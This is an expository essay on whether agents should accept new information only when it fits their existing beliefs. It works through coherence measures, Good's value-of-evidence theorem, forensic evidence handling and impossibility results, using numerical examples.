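# Coherence as a criterion for accepting new information in learning

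## What it means to accept data because it fits

In the theory of knowledge, coherence is the degree to which the beliefs in a set support one another. Philosophers have argued for most of a century over whether coherence gives people a reason to think their beliefs are true. A narrower proposal about learning is that an agent should accept new information if it makes the agent's picture of the world more coherent, and reject it otherwise. Versions of this idea appear in epistemology, cybernetics, neuroscience and machine learning.

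In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment announced that neutrinos had travelled from CERN to the Gran Sasso Laboratory in Italy faster than light. Their result far exceeded the usual statistical threshold for a discovery, but few colleagues believed it. The philosophers Trpin and Justin recount in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry* that many physicists suspected an error of method because the result clashed so sharply with relativity. Investigators later found a faulty fibre-optic connection, and the corrected measurements agreed with relativity.

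When the sceptics first doubted the result, they could not say what was wrong with it. Their only reason was that this one report conflicted with a large body of physics. The thesis makes their reaction a general policy of treating such a conflict as a reason in itself not to accept a report.

### Accepting, revising, seeking

The physicists had to decide whether to accept the measurement, meaning whether to let it count at all when they drew conclusions about neutrinos. If they accepted it, they had to decide how far to change their confidence in relativity. They also had to decide which data to seek next. Writers on coherence often fail to distinguish such questions. Erik Olsson makes this complaint in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, where he lists, as separate problems, when a person may accept a new observation and what a person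 should believe when the data may contradict each other.

A physicist can disbelieve the OPERA result without refusing any data. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that neutrinos travel faster than light, and that the published reading is a thousand times more probable if they do than if they do not. The reading raises her odds a thousandfold, to about one in a thousand. She has accepted it and still thinks the hypothesis is almost certainly false. A second independent reading of the same strength would bring her to even odds, and a third to a thousand to one in favour. A colleague who refuses each reading because it clashes with relativity stays at one in a million no matter how many laboratories report the effect.

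Accepting what a report claims is also a bigger step than accepting that someone made the report. A reader who rejects a newspaper story still knows that the newspaper printed it, which is evidence at least about the newspaper. Under the principle of total evidence, which holds that beliefs should rest on all the evidence one has, she may disbelieve the story but must still take into account that it appeared. A coherence filter is a rule for refusing new data if accepting it would lower the coherence of what the agent already believes. An agent that follows this rule violates the principle if it discards both the claim and the fact that the claim was reported. Trpin and Justin concede that their own simulated agents do this, since they return to their earlier beliefs after a refusal as though no data had arrived.

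### Consistency, coherence and probabilistic coherence

A set of beliefs or statements is consistent if it contains no contradiction. It is coherent to the extent that its members also support or predict one another. Laurence BonJour, whose *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) is a central defence of coherence theory, illustrated the difference with two sets of statements, which Bovens and Hartmann repeat in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003). In the first, all ravens are black, a certain bird is a raven, and the bird is black. In the second, a chair is brown, electrons carry negative charge, and today is Thursday. Both sets are consistent, but only the statements in the first are related to one another.

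Philosophers have found it hard to define how the members of a coherent set must be related. In 1934, A. C. Ewing required each member to follow logically from the rest. In a counterexample from Olsson's encyclopedia entry, John was at the scene of a robbery, owns the type of gun the robber used, and paid a large sum into his bank account the next day. None of these facts can be deduced from the other two, but they clearly fit together. In 1946, C. I. Lewis used probability instead of deduction, defining a set as coherent when the other members, taken together, make each member more probable.

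BonJour required logical consistency, and held that coherence increases with probabilistic consistency and with the number and strength of the inferential links between beliefs. It decreases when the system divides into unconnected parts or contains unexplained anomalies. He gave no rule for weighing these criteria against each other, so his account does not settle whether a system with more links but also more anomalies than its rival is more coherent. That is a serious gap for a learner, which has to compare its beliefs before and after each new item.

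Probabilistic coherence means that an agent's degrees of belief obey the probability axioms, which has little to do with fit. The axioms set three requirements: no degree of belief is negative, a certain truth gets 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible things holds is the sum of their separate probabilities. Someone who gives 0.7 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain breaks these rules, because the two numbers should add up to 1.

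The Bayesian rule for changing one's beliefs is conditioning. After learning the evidence E, the agent sets its new probability for a hypothesis H to its old probability for H given E:

new P(H) = P(H and E) / P(E)

If the old probabilities obeyed the axioms, the new ones do too. The new probability of H, P(H and E)/P(E), cannot be negative, because its numerator is at least zero and its denominator is positive. If H is certain to be true, the numerator and denominator are equal, so the result is 1. If H and K cannot both hold, then "H and E" and "K and E" cannot both hold either, so their probabilities add, and they still add after division by P(E). The argument requires only that P(E) is above zero, whatever the content of E and however badly it fits.

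Probabilistic coherence cannot be used to select data, because an agent that updates by conditioning remains coherent after every possible observation, including the OPERA reading. Anyone who wants to choose data for its coherence must therefore mean mutual support, and needs a way to measure it.

### Three measures

Let A be the statement that a restaurant is crowded on some evening, and B the statement that it is noisy. Suppose an agent holds these invented probabilities.

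| | Noisy | Not noisy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Not crowded | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

Tomoji Shogenji's measure, from 1999, divides the probability that both statements are true by the value it would have if they were independent:

Shogenji = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)) = 0.3 / (0.4 × 0.4) = 1.875

A value of 1 means that the statements are irrelevant to each other, like those about the chair, the electrons and Thursday. The measure is meant to capture how much statements depend on each other. For example, when the agent learns that the restaurant is crowded, its probability for noise rises from 0.4 to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, a factor of 1.875.

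Olsson and David Glass each proposed a different measure in 2002. Theirs divides the probability that both statements are true by the probability that at least one is:

Olsson–Glass = P(A and B) / P(A or B) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

Sixty per cent of the evenings that are crowded or noisy are both. The measure reflects the intuition that coherence is agreement. It runs from 0, for statements that are never true together, to 1, for statements that are always true or false together.

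The Olsson–Glass and Shogenji measures of coherence can score the same testimony differently. Suppose two witnesses each name John as the culprit, and the prior probability of his guilt is 0.1. Two other witnesses each say only that it was John, Paul or Mary, a claim with a prior probability of 0.3. Both pairs agree completely, so both score 1 on the Olsson–Glass measure. Shogenji's measure gives 10 to the pair who name John and about 3.3 to the vaguer pair. If a third witness also names John, the Shogenji value rises from 10 to 100, while the Olsson–Glass value stays at 1. Olsson has suggested that his measure shows how far the reports agree, while Shogenji's shows how striking their agreement is.

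Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, combine the two intuitions, though their measure does not strictly satisfy either of the principles behind them. They divide the actual overlap by the overlap the statements would have if they were independent and each kept its own probability:

Hartmann–Trpin = [P(A and B) / P(A or B)] / [P(A) × P(B) / (1 − P(not A) × P(not B))]

For the restaurant, the independent overlap is 0.16 / 0.64 = 0.25, so the measure gives 0.6 / 0.25 = 2.4. As with Shogenji's measure, 1 is the neutral point. All three formulas extend directly to longer lists of statements. Many rival measures exist, and Olsson's survey finds nothing close to a consensus on which to use.

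### Yardsticks from statistics and machine learning

A coherence measure compares an agent's beliefs only with one another. Statisticians and engineers usually judge a learner by how well its probabilities match the world or predict the data, and they have three closely related ways to do this.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a true distribution P and a learner's distribution Q, it is the sum over all outcomes of P(x) × log[P(x) / Q(x)], and it is zero when the two are equal. Suppose the restaurant table gives the true frequencies, and a learner has the overall frequencies of crowding and noise right but treats the two as unrelated. This learner gives the four kinds of evening probabilities of 0.16, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.36. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is about 0.26 bits. Trpin and Justin grade their simulated agents by KL divergence.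 The agents cannot grade themselves this way because they do not know the true distribution.

Log loss, the usual training objective of language models, is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what occurred, so computing it for a model requires only the data. The loss from a single evening can be misleading. On a crowded but quiet evening, the careless learner's loss is 2.06 bits, while that of a learner with the correct table is 3.32. Over many evenings, however, the careless learner averages 1.94 bits per evening and the correct one 1.69. The difference between these averages is the KL divergence.

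Description length is the number of bits needed to store data using a given model, and a shorter description means that the model captures more regularity. At the rates just given, a thousand evenings take about 1,942 bits with the careless model and 1,685 with the correct one, plus the bits needed to write down each model. The saving comes entirely from the link between crowding and noise. In that limited sense, a learner who seeks short descriptions is looking for coherence in the data, although it still has to store the evenings that do not fit.

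### When to judge

A coherence test must also specify when it applies. An immediate criterion tests each item as it arrives. The strict version accepts an item only if it raises coherence, while the lenient version, which Trpin and Justin give their agents, accepts any item that does not lower it. Under a long-run criterion, the agent assesses how coherent its beliefs have become after many items.

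In a textbook case from Olsson's encyclopedia entry, Jane tells you that Tweety is a bird, and Carl tells you that Tweety cannot fly. The two reports fit badly, and you may suspect that one of them is wrong. Then Rick tells you that Tweety is a penguin, which explains how both reports can be true.

In an invented population of 1,000 animals, 200 are birds. Ten of the birds cannot fly, and five of those ten are penguins. Of the other 800 animals, 780 cannot fly. Tweety is drawn at random from the 1,000.

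| Statements about Tweety | Shogenji | Olsson–Glass | Hartmann–Trpin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, cannot fly | 0.063 | 0.010 | 0.054 |
| Bird, cannot fly, penguin | 6.3 | 0.005 | 5.4 |

Shogenji's measure rises a hundredfold when Rick speaks, and the Hartmann–Trpin measure rises by about as much. Carl's report therefore brings a gain in coherence or accuracy only after further data or further learning. The Olsson–Glass value, however, halves when Rick speaks. Koscholke and Schippers proved in 2015 that adding a statement can never raise this value, because its numerator, the probability that every statement is true, can only shrink, and its denominator, the probability that at least one is true, can only grow. A learner who used this measure to apply the strict immediate criterion to a growing list of statements would accept nothing. Trpin and Justin's agents avoid this problem because they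 always compare two states described by the same number of statements.

In the Tweety example, an agent using a lenient filter with Shogenji's measure starts with Jane's report, which scores 1, as any single statement does. Adding Carl's report would lower the score to 0.063, so the agent rejects it. Adding Rick's report to Jane's raises the score to 5, so the agent accepts it. Rejecting Carl's report does little harm here, since anyone who knows about penguins can work out that Tweety does not fly. But the agent is lucky that Rick speaks up. Carl's puzzling report gave people a reason to ask Rick, and an agent that has discarded it may never look for the answer.

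The order in which reports arrive also matters. If Rick had spoken before Carl, the filter would have accepted all three reports. A conditioning agent avoids this problem, because the probability of a hypothesis given three reports does not depend on their order.

A long-run criterion avoids these accidents, but the agent has to keep unexplained items without yet believing them, and it can't judge a new report as soon as it arrives. BonJour's own criterion was long-run, since he wanted a system of beliefs to stay coherent while observation kept adding to it.

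### Who has held the thesis

BonJour used coherence to explain justification, not to filter data. He held that coherence justifies a whole system of beliefs, and that a single belief inherits its justification from the system. Gilbert Harman came closer to a rule for learners in *Change in View* (1986), where he treated reasoning as a change of belief that should increase explanatory coherence while giving up as little as possible of what one already believes. Ted Poston's later theory, as described in Syndicate's *Reason and Explanation*, keeps this conservative element. On his theory, an explanation is better the less it damages background beliefs, the more it explains, and the simpler it is, so a disruptive explanation can still be the best one.

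Francis Heylighen's *Coherence* (1998), on the Principia Cybernetica Web, holds that new ideas must fit what the learner already knows. This is the bluntest statement of the criterion, and it comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in organisms and machines. Heylighen considers consistency too weak a test because unrelated facts can pass it, so he also requires ideas to connect with and support each other. He argues that learning works by strengthening associations, so an idea with no connection to existing knowledge "simply cannot be learnt". He offers no experiment for this, and taken literally it is too strong, since people do memorise arbitrary telephone numbers. It is more plausible as a claim about how easily people learn. Even if it correctly describes how people learn, it doesn't show that they learn well that way.

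In the most recent version, increasing coherence is a function of consciousness. The California Institute for Machine Consciousness (CIMC) is a research organisation that aims to characterise consciousness formally and test its theories by building artificial systems. Its *Foundational White Paper* proposes that consciousness is a functional pattern that involves coherence maximization, the perception of one's own perceiving, and self-organizing development. *Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) and the Human Consciousness Hypothesis (HCH)* (Safron, Klimaj and Sheikhbahaee, 2026) develops the coherence claim, describing consciousness as a "coherence-maximizing process" that reduces constraint violations among mental representations and directs attention to conflicts between them.

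A mind that attends to a conflict has already taken in the conflicting item, so the proposal concerns how to revise beliefs and what to look at next, and has little to do with filtering out new information. It is still a hypothesis, which Safron and colleagues support with theoretical argument and leave to be tested on future machines.

### The isolation objection

The isolation objection is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so a system of beliefs can be highly coherent and have no contact with the world. A well-made novel, for example, can be as coherent as a true history. A related objection is that for any coherent system, one can imagine others that are equally coherent but incompatible with it. Both problems affect a learner that accepts new information only when it fits what it already believes. If its first beliefs come from a novel, it will accept more fiction that fits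 them and reject accurate reports that contradict them.

Heylighen accepts that people have no access to an outside reality. He takes the constructivist view that the subject builds knowledge to get along in the world as it experiences it. He argues that the lack of access is no obstacle, since people only ever compare models with other models. BonJour could not answer in this way. In a passage that Hauptli (2013) quotes in *Lectures on Bonjour’s The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 8*, he demands that a theory of knowledge give some reason to think that people who follow its standards are likely to reach the truth.

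BonJour's reply relies on what he called cognitively spontaneous beliefs, which come to a person without inference. *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* quotes his example of a red book on a desk. BonJour looks at the desk and finds himself believing that a book of a certain size, shape and shade of red is there. The world outside his system of beliefs causes this belief, but the rest of the system justifies it, because it includes the view that beliefs of this kind are usually right. Under his observation requirement, any system of empirical beliefs must treat a good range of spontaneous beliefs as reliable. Someone who adopts a novel as her system of beliefs then runs into trouble, because she keeps forming beliefs from what she sees that the novel does not predict, and she is committed to taking them seriously.

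The requirement is ambiguous. It may ask only that the system contain beliefs *about* observation, but a novel whose narrator keeps reporting what she sees would satisfy that, so the objection about rival systems would still apply. Or it may ask that some beliefs really come from observation. That secures contact with the world, but through something other than coherence. BonJour himself came to think that the objection survived his reply, and he later moved away from coherentism.

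Most coherence theorists require more than coherence before accepting a report. Lewis held that each report needs some credibility of its own before agreement among reports can add to it, and Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence likewise gives observations some initial acceptability. Bovens and Hartmann add that the sources must be independent. In their murder case, one source says that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The fit between these reports should make a detective more confident in the story if the sources observed these things separately, but not if they conferred or if two of them guessed their parts from the jacket. Coherence also doesn't help if the sources are perfectly reliable, since the story is then certain anyway, or if they answer at random.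 Even when the sources are independent and partly reliable, proofs show that no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two stories is more probable.

The requirement that reports be independent is a particular problem for a coherence filter. If an agent accepts only reports that fit its beliefs, the accepted reports will agree even if those beliefs are false, because the agent's own selection has made the reports dependent on one another.

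## A Bayesian learner that refuses no evidence

An agent that updates by conditioning refuses no data, as the principle of total evidence requires. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should follow this principle and prefer a probability based on all the evidence to one based on only part of it. The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a short proof that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent who will condition on it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

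Carl Hempel and Patrick Suppes thought the probability axioms settled the matter, because if an agent is certain of some evidence F, its probability for any hypothesis must equal the probability of that hypothesis given F. Schurz (2024), in *The Principle of Total Evidence*, objects that an agent can escape this by lowering its probability for F. He imagines someone in a sunny region whose barometer falls. The reading makes rain very likely, but she wants to keep believing the weather will be good, so she treats the reading as doubtful. Her beliefs now fit together better and still obey the axioms. Seeing what is wrong with her policy requires looking at how it harms her.

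### Good's proof

Suppose an agent must choose an act a, whose utility u(a, s) depends on an unknown state s of the world. If she chooses now, the best she can expect is

V(now) = max over a of Σ_s P(s) u(a, s)

She could instead observe which of several outcomes e occurs and then choose. Since P(s) is the sum of P(e) P(s | e) over all outcomes, the value of choosing now can also be written as

V(now) = max over a of Σ_e P(e) [Σ_s P(s | e) u(a, s)]

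If she looks first, she can pick the best act for each outcome separately:

V(look) = Σ_e P(e) [max over a of Σ_s P(s | e) u(a, s)]

An agent who chooses now must use the same act for every possible outcome of the observation. If she looks first, she can keep that act when it is still the best and switch when another is better. She does at least as well under each outcome, so V(look) cannot be less than V(now). The two are equal only if a single act is best whatever she observes.

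In Schurz's example, the probability of rain is 0.2, which becomes 0.95 if the barometer falls and 0.15 if it does not. These numbers imply that the barometer falls on one day in sixteen. Taking an umbrella is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, and leaving it at home is worth 0.

| Policy | If the barometer falls | If it does not fall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 2.8 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
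| Never take it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take it only if the barometer falls | 2.8 | 0 | 0.175 |

The whole gain of 0.175 comes from the rare reading that conflicts with the expectation of a dry day. An agent who accepts only the readings that fit this expectation leaves her umbrella at home every day, so she gains nothing from the barometer.

Paul Horwich objected that the proof applies only to practical choices. Schurz replies that a prediction is also an act whose utility is its score, and that the proof holds for every way of scoring. Under log loss, a forecaster who ignores the barometer and always gives rain a probability of 0.2 expects to lose 0.72 bits a day, while one who reads it expects to lose 0.59.

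Good's guarantee applies to the average over all possible outcomes, as the agent estimates it before looking. On one day in 320, the barometer falls and she carries the umbrella, but the day stays dry, so she would have done better not to look.

### Where the assumptions fail

Good's agent becomes certain of what she observes, but someone who glimpses the barometer in poor light may be only 70 per cent sure that it fell. Richard Jeffrey's rule averages the probabilities of rain given a fall and given no fall, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, which gives rain a probability of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.71. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's conclusion to agents who update in this way, proving that free information never has negative expected value for them either.

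The cost of gathering evidence is a more serious matter. The agent should not read the barometer if doing so costs more than 0.175 units of utility. Schurz regards negligible cost as the only essential assumption, but every real learner spends time and memory on the information it takes in.

Conditioning also takes computation. To condition exactly on arbitrary evidence, an agent needs a probability for every combination of the statements it considers, and thirty yes-or-no statements have more than a billion combinations. A Bayesian network needs far fewer probabilities because it records only the direct dependencies between statements, but exact calculation can still be infeasible in a large network. Real learners therefore approximate. Good's proof doesn't cover an agent who expects to update badly. For example, a juror who knows that a gruesome photograph will sway her more than it should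 may reasonably prefer not to see it.

The proof also requires that the state of the world be independent of the agent's choice. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's general conclusion "clearly false". Several of his cases resemble Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already set the payoffs based on a forecast of the agent's choice. Schurz answers that advice makes sense only for an agent who is free to follow it, and that agents in such cases are not free. This reply restricts the theorem more than it defends it, since an agent whose choices are predictable still has to choose.

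Some agents have no exact probability for some claims. Suppose someone knows that a coin is fair but has no idea how probable some unrelated claim is. A friend who has seen the coin tells her that it landed heads if and only if the claim is true. Her probability for heads was exactly 0.5, and now it could be anything between 0 and 1. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing theories of how such agents should decide.

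Lara Buchak argues that a risk-averse agent may also have reason to refuse free evidence. Schurz replies that ordinary risk aversion can be built into the utility function, so the proof still holds. Buchak's agents square their probabilities instead. Schurz finds this close to incoherent, because such an agent can plan to perform an act whether or not some condition holds, then abandon the plan once the condition holds.

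### Evidence that helps an expert and misleads a court

Information that benefits the person who receives it can still harm other people. Schurz's example is instructions for building a bomb. In *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence*, Sikorski and Gebharter (2025) argue against the principle using a subtler form of this problem that arises in forensic laboratories.

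A fingerprint examiner has a print from a crime scene that is too poor to support an identification on its own. She also knows that a DNA test has implicated the suspect. DNA analysis is more reliable than fingerprint analysis and the two usually agree, so she will be right more often if she lets the DNA result influence her. Her report then goes to a judge who also has the DNA report. If the judge treats the two reports as independent, the judge counts part of the DNA evidence twice.

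Suppose the odds of guilt are even after the DNA test, and the print alone would raise them to two to one. The examiner relies on the DNA result and declares a match. If the judge knows that a declared match normally multiplies the odds by a hundred, she puts the odds at a hundred to one.

Forensic methodologists therefore want examiners to use only task-relevant information, which is information that would affect how probable the evidence is even if one already knew whether the hypothesis was true. The surface on which the print was found is task-relevant, but the DNA result is not. Sikorski and Gebharter propose two restricted principles of total evidence for experts following well-defined procedures. One tells the expert to use all the evidence that the procedure can take as input, and the other to use all the task-relevant evidence. They think the judge should still consider everything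 because she follows no such procedure. They acknowledge that nobody has measured how task-irrelevant information affects real verdicts, though a 2022 simulation study supports their concern.

The case is consistent with Good's theorem, because the examiner's own judgement does improve. The harm comes from the examiner passing on only a one-word verdict, since the judge cannot work out from it what the print showed by itself. Hiding the DNA result from the examiner is also unlike using a coherence filter, because the laboratory hides the result whether or not it agrees with the print, while a filter removes only results that disagree.

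### Doubting the source

A Bayesian who hears something improbable can doubt the source and still count the report as evidence. Suppose a hypothesis H has a prior probability of 0.01, and several independent sources report on it. Each source is reliable with probability 0.8. A reliable source reports the truth, and an unreliable one reports H or not-H with equal probability.

If H is true, a source reports it with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If H is false, only an unreliable source can report it, and the probability is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Each report of H therefore multiplies the odds on H by nine. The prior odds are 1 to 99, so after n reports

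P(H) = 9ⁿ / (9ⁿ + 99)

The learner can also compute the probability that the first source is reliable. A reliable source would have reported H only if H were true, and if H is true, the chance that the source is reliable is 0.8 / 0.9, or 8/9. After any number of agreeing reports, the probability that the source is reliable is therefore 8/9 of the current probability of H.

The table also gives the entropy of the learner's belief in H, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the learner is certain and 1 bit when the odds are even. For a probability p it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

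| Reports of H | Probability of H | First source is reliable | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.985 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.89 | 0.02 |

The first report makes H eight times as probable, but it lowers the source's credibility far more than it supports H, because a bad source is a better explanation of the report than a one-in-a-hundred event. When two more sources agree with the first, H becomes the better explanation, and the first source regains almost all of its former credibility.

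If reliability is a lasting trait, this affects everything else the source has reported. Suppose the first source also reports K, an unrelated claim with a prior of 0.5. If the source had never mentioned H, its report would have raised the probability of K to 0.9. After its unsupported report of H, the probability reaches only 0.54. Once two other sources confirm H, it rises to 0.89 without any new report about K. A learner that had discarded the first source's reports could not make this correction.

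The learner's certainty falls before it rises. Entropy is highest after two reports and drops below its starting level only after the fifth. A learner that accepted only reports that made it more certain would refuse the first report and remain at 0.01, then refuse every later report for the same reason. A lenient coherence filter using Shogenji's measure would also refuse the first report. The belief that H is false scores 1 on its own, and adding the fact that a source reported H lowers the score to 0.1 / 0.108, or about 0.93.

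Before the first source reports, however, the learner should expect to become *more* certain. The source will deny H with probability 0.892, lowering entropy to about 0.01 bits, and report H with probability 0.108, raising it to 0.41 bits. The average is 0.06 bits, below the starting value of 0.08. The learner can expect this reduction only if it will accept either report.

This all depends on the sources making errors independently. Agreement among several sources soon outweighs random noise, whose errors point in no particular direction, but it may not outweigh systematic bias, whose errors follow a pattern. Suppose the five reports are readings from a single instrument, which has a 0.2 chance of a fault that makes it always indicate H and is otherwise accurate. Five readings of H are then certain if H is true and have a probability of 0.2 if it is false. They raise the probability of H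 from 0.01 to only 0.05, and a thousand more readings would not raise it further. A learner that mistook them for independent reports would reach 0.998. The loose cable in the OPERA experiment produced systematic errors of this kind, and conditioning protects a learner against them only if its model allows for them.

### Why the order of evidence does not matter

When a Bayesian conditions on E₁ and then on E₂, the probability of E₁ cancels out of the calculation, leaving

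P(H | E₁ and E₂) = P(H and E₁ and E₂) / P(E₁ and E₂)

The reverse order gives the same answer, because "E₁ and E₂" is the same statement as "E₂ and E₁". In the source model, each report of H multiplies the odds by nine and each denial divides them by nine, so the order of the reports and denials does not affect the final odds.

A learner with a filter can reach opposite conclusions from the same reports, depending on their order. Suppose H starts at 0.5, and the learner refuses any report that would lower its certainty. Of ten sources of the same quality as before, one affirms H and nine deny it. If the affirmation comes first, the learner moves to 0.9. Each denial would take it back to 0.5, so it refuses all nine and stays at 0.9. If a denial comes first, the learner moves to 0.1, accepts the other denials, refuses the affirmation, and ends almost certain that H is false. A conditioning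 learner gives H a probability of about one in 43 million in either case.

Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence can make order matter even without a filter. If the learner sets the probability that the barometer fell to 0.7 after one glimpse and to 0.4 after a later one, it ends at 0.4, but if the glimpses come in the opposite order, it ends at 0.7. Order does not matter if the learner instead records how strongly each glimpse favours a fall, as the source model does for reports, because it multiplies those strengths and the product is the same in any order.

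### A rule for adding claims

A conditioning learner has a probability for every claim, but it may also keep a list of claims that it simply believes. The standard logical theory of belief revision, known as AGM after its three founders, describes how to adjust the old beliefs once the learner has decided to accept a new claim. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2000) proposed a probabilistic rule for deciding whether to accept the new claim in the first place.

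They assume independent and equally reliable sources. A source reports a claim with probability p if the claim is true and with a smaller probability q if it is false. The ratio x = q/p is near 0 for very reliable sources and equals 1 for sources that answer at random. In the worked example above it is 1/9. For a list of m claims, let aᵢ be the prior probability that exactly i of them are false. After a source has reported each claim, the probability that all of them are true is

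acceptance = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₘxᵐ)

The learner adds a new claim if doing so does not lower the acceptance value of its list. It can therefore believe an implausible claim from an excellent source, or a plausible one from a mediocre source. If it has no idea how reliable its sources are, Bovens and Hartmann have it average the acceptance value over all values of x between 0 and 1.

Bovens and Hartmann's rule is close to a coherence test. They measure coherence as the learner's actual confidence in the list, divided by the confidence it would have had if all the claims were equivalent and had the same joint probability. The acceptance value is this ratio multiplied by a weight that approaches 1 as the sources become more reliable or the list grows. They infer, assuming a conjecture they do not prove, that the decision then depends more and more on whether the new claim raises coherence.

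The rule can still go wrong if the learner applies it one claim at a time. When x is 0.01, the invented population of 1,000 animals that Tweety came from gives the following values.

| Claims about Tweety | Acceptance value |
|---|---|
| Bird | 0.96 |
| Bird, cannot fly | 0.51 |
| Bird, penguin | 0.71 |
| Bird, cannot fly, penguin | 0.97 |

A learner that believes Jane's report will add neither Carl's claim nor Rick's, since each on its own lowers the value, but it would add both if it considered them together. If the learner deletes the reports behind the claims it doesn't add, it is using the rule to filter evidence and will never reach 0.97. If it keeps those reports in a Bayesian network, it will find the value of 0.97 when the third report arrives, whatever order they come in, and can then revise its list.

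### Why coherence cannot guarantee truth

Bovens and Hartmann proved in 2003 that, even with everything else equal, no measure of coherence always gives the higher score to the set of reports that is more likely to be true. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, state the result as a conflict between four principles:

- Separability: with other factors fixed, more coherent information deserves more confidence.
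- Holism: coherence applies to sets of any size.
- Ordering: of any two sets, one is at least as coherent as the other, and these rankings are transitive.
- Probabilism: the coherence of a set depends only on the probabilities of its members and their combinations.

They use the same model of independent, partially reliable sources. In their counterexample, two sets of three claims have the same prior probability of being entirely true.

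| Prior probability | Set S | Set T |
|---|---|---|
| All three true | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Exactly one false | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Exactly two false | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| All three false | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| **Confidence after the reports** | | |
| Good sources (x = 0.1) | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Poor sources (x = 0.5) | 0.17 | 0.15 |

When the sources are good, the main danger is that exactly one of them has erred, which is more likely for S. When they are poor, two errors are also a real danger, which counts heavily against T. The learner should therefore trust T more if its sources are good and S more if they are poor. But under Probabilism, coherence does not depend on the quality of the sources. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, there is a level of reliability at which the learner should trust the other more. Holding the prior probability of being true fixed does not help, because it is already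 the same for both sets.

The problem does not arise for pairs of claims. When two pairs have the same prior probability of both claims being true, which pair deserves more confidence depends only on the probability that exactly one claim is false. The pair for which this is lower deserves more confidence at every level of reliability.

Bovens and Hartmann think Ordering is the weakest of the four principles. In their earlier paper, two witnesses report where a body lies on a map of Tokyo divided into 100 equally likely squares. One names squares 41 to 60 and the other names 51 to 70. Reports of 50 to 60 and 51 to 61 would clearly be more coherent. Reports of 26 to 60 and 41 to 75 would be vaguer than the original pair, but a larger share of each would overlap. Bovens and Hartmann's measure makes these vaguer reports more coherent than the original pair when the sources are good and less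 coherent when they are poor, so they conclude that neither pair is more coherent outright. Giving up Ordering avoids the contradiction, but a learner that selects data for coherence will then meet cases that its rule does not settle.

Erik Olsson published a different proof in 2005 for the simplest case, in which two witnesses make the same report. Each witness is either fully reliable or guessing, and the learner does not know which. A guessing witness names each suspect with a probability equal to that suspect's prior probability. We can compare two cases in which the witnesses name the same person, one with ten equally likely suspects and the other with two.

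| Chance that each witness is reliable | Guilt, ten suspects | Guilt, two suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Agreement on one of ten suspects makes the learner more confident that the witnesses were not guessing than agreement on one of two does, but the accusation also starts from a lower prior. The first effect is stronger when the witnesses are fairly likely to be reliable, and the second when they are probably guessing, so which accusation ends up more probable depends on how likely the witnesses are to be reliable. The same is true of any prior for the suspect's guilt and one much closer to zero. A coherence measure that never ranks the less probable accusation higher must therefore give every pair of identical reports the same score. The Olsson–Glass measure does this. Shogenji's measure gives agreement on one of ten suspects a higher score than agreement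 on one of two, so it sometimes ranks the less probable accusation higher.

Michael Huemer, Olsson, and Bovens and Hartmann also proved that, under certain conditions, coherence cannot raise the probability of a claim. In *Coherence & Confirmation*, Poston (2021) explains that philosophers usually take these theorems to show that each report must first support the claim by itself, much as Lewis held. Poston thinks the theorems have limits. The acceptance formula fits the usual reading, since the learner's confidence stays at a₀ when x is 1.

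In *Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?*, Shogenji tries to reconcile the negative results with the intuition that agreement among independent pieces of evidence is a sign of truth. In his simple model, the prior probability of a hypothesis and the separate bearing of each piece of evidence on it completely determine the final probability. Likewise, in the worked example with five sources, the prior odds and the factor of nine for each report determine the answer, so a measure of coherence adds nothing.

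### Coherence as an indicator of truth

In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin reply that a measure of coherence can be useful without ranking every pair of sets correctly, just as a medical test can be good even if it sometimes gives a healthy person a worse result than a sick one. They propose to judge measures by how well they track truth, meaning how reliably a high score goes with true information across many cases. They test this by computer simulation, following a method that Igor Douven had used for measures of confirmation, and report that their own measure does better than its rivals.

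They prefer this test to abstract principles partly because the principles rarely apply. A popular principle, which they call Dependence, requires a set to score above a fixed threshold if all its subsets are positively correlated, and below it if all are negatively correlated. When they generated 10,000 random probability distributions for sets of each size, Dependence applied to 2,400 of the sets with three claims, 227 with four, nine with five, and none with six.

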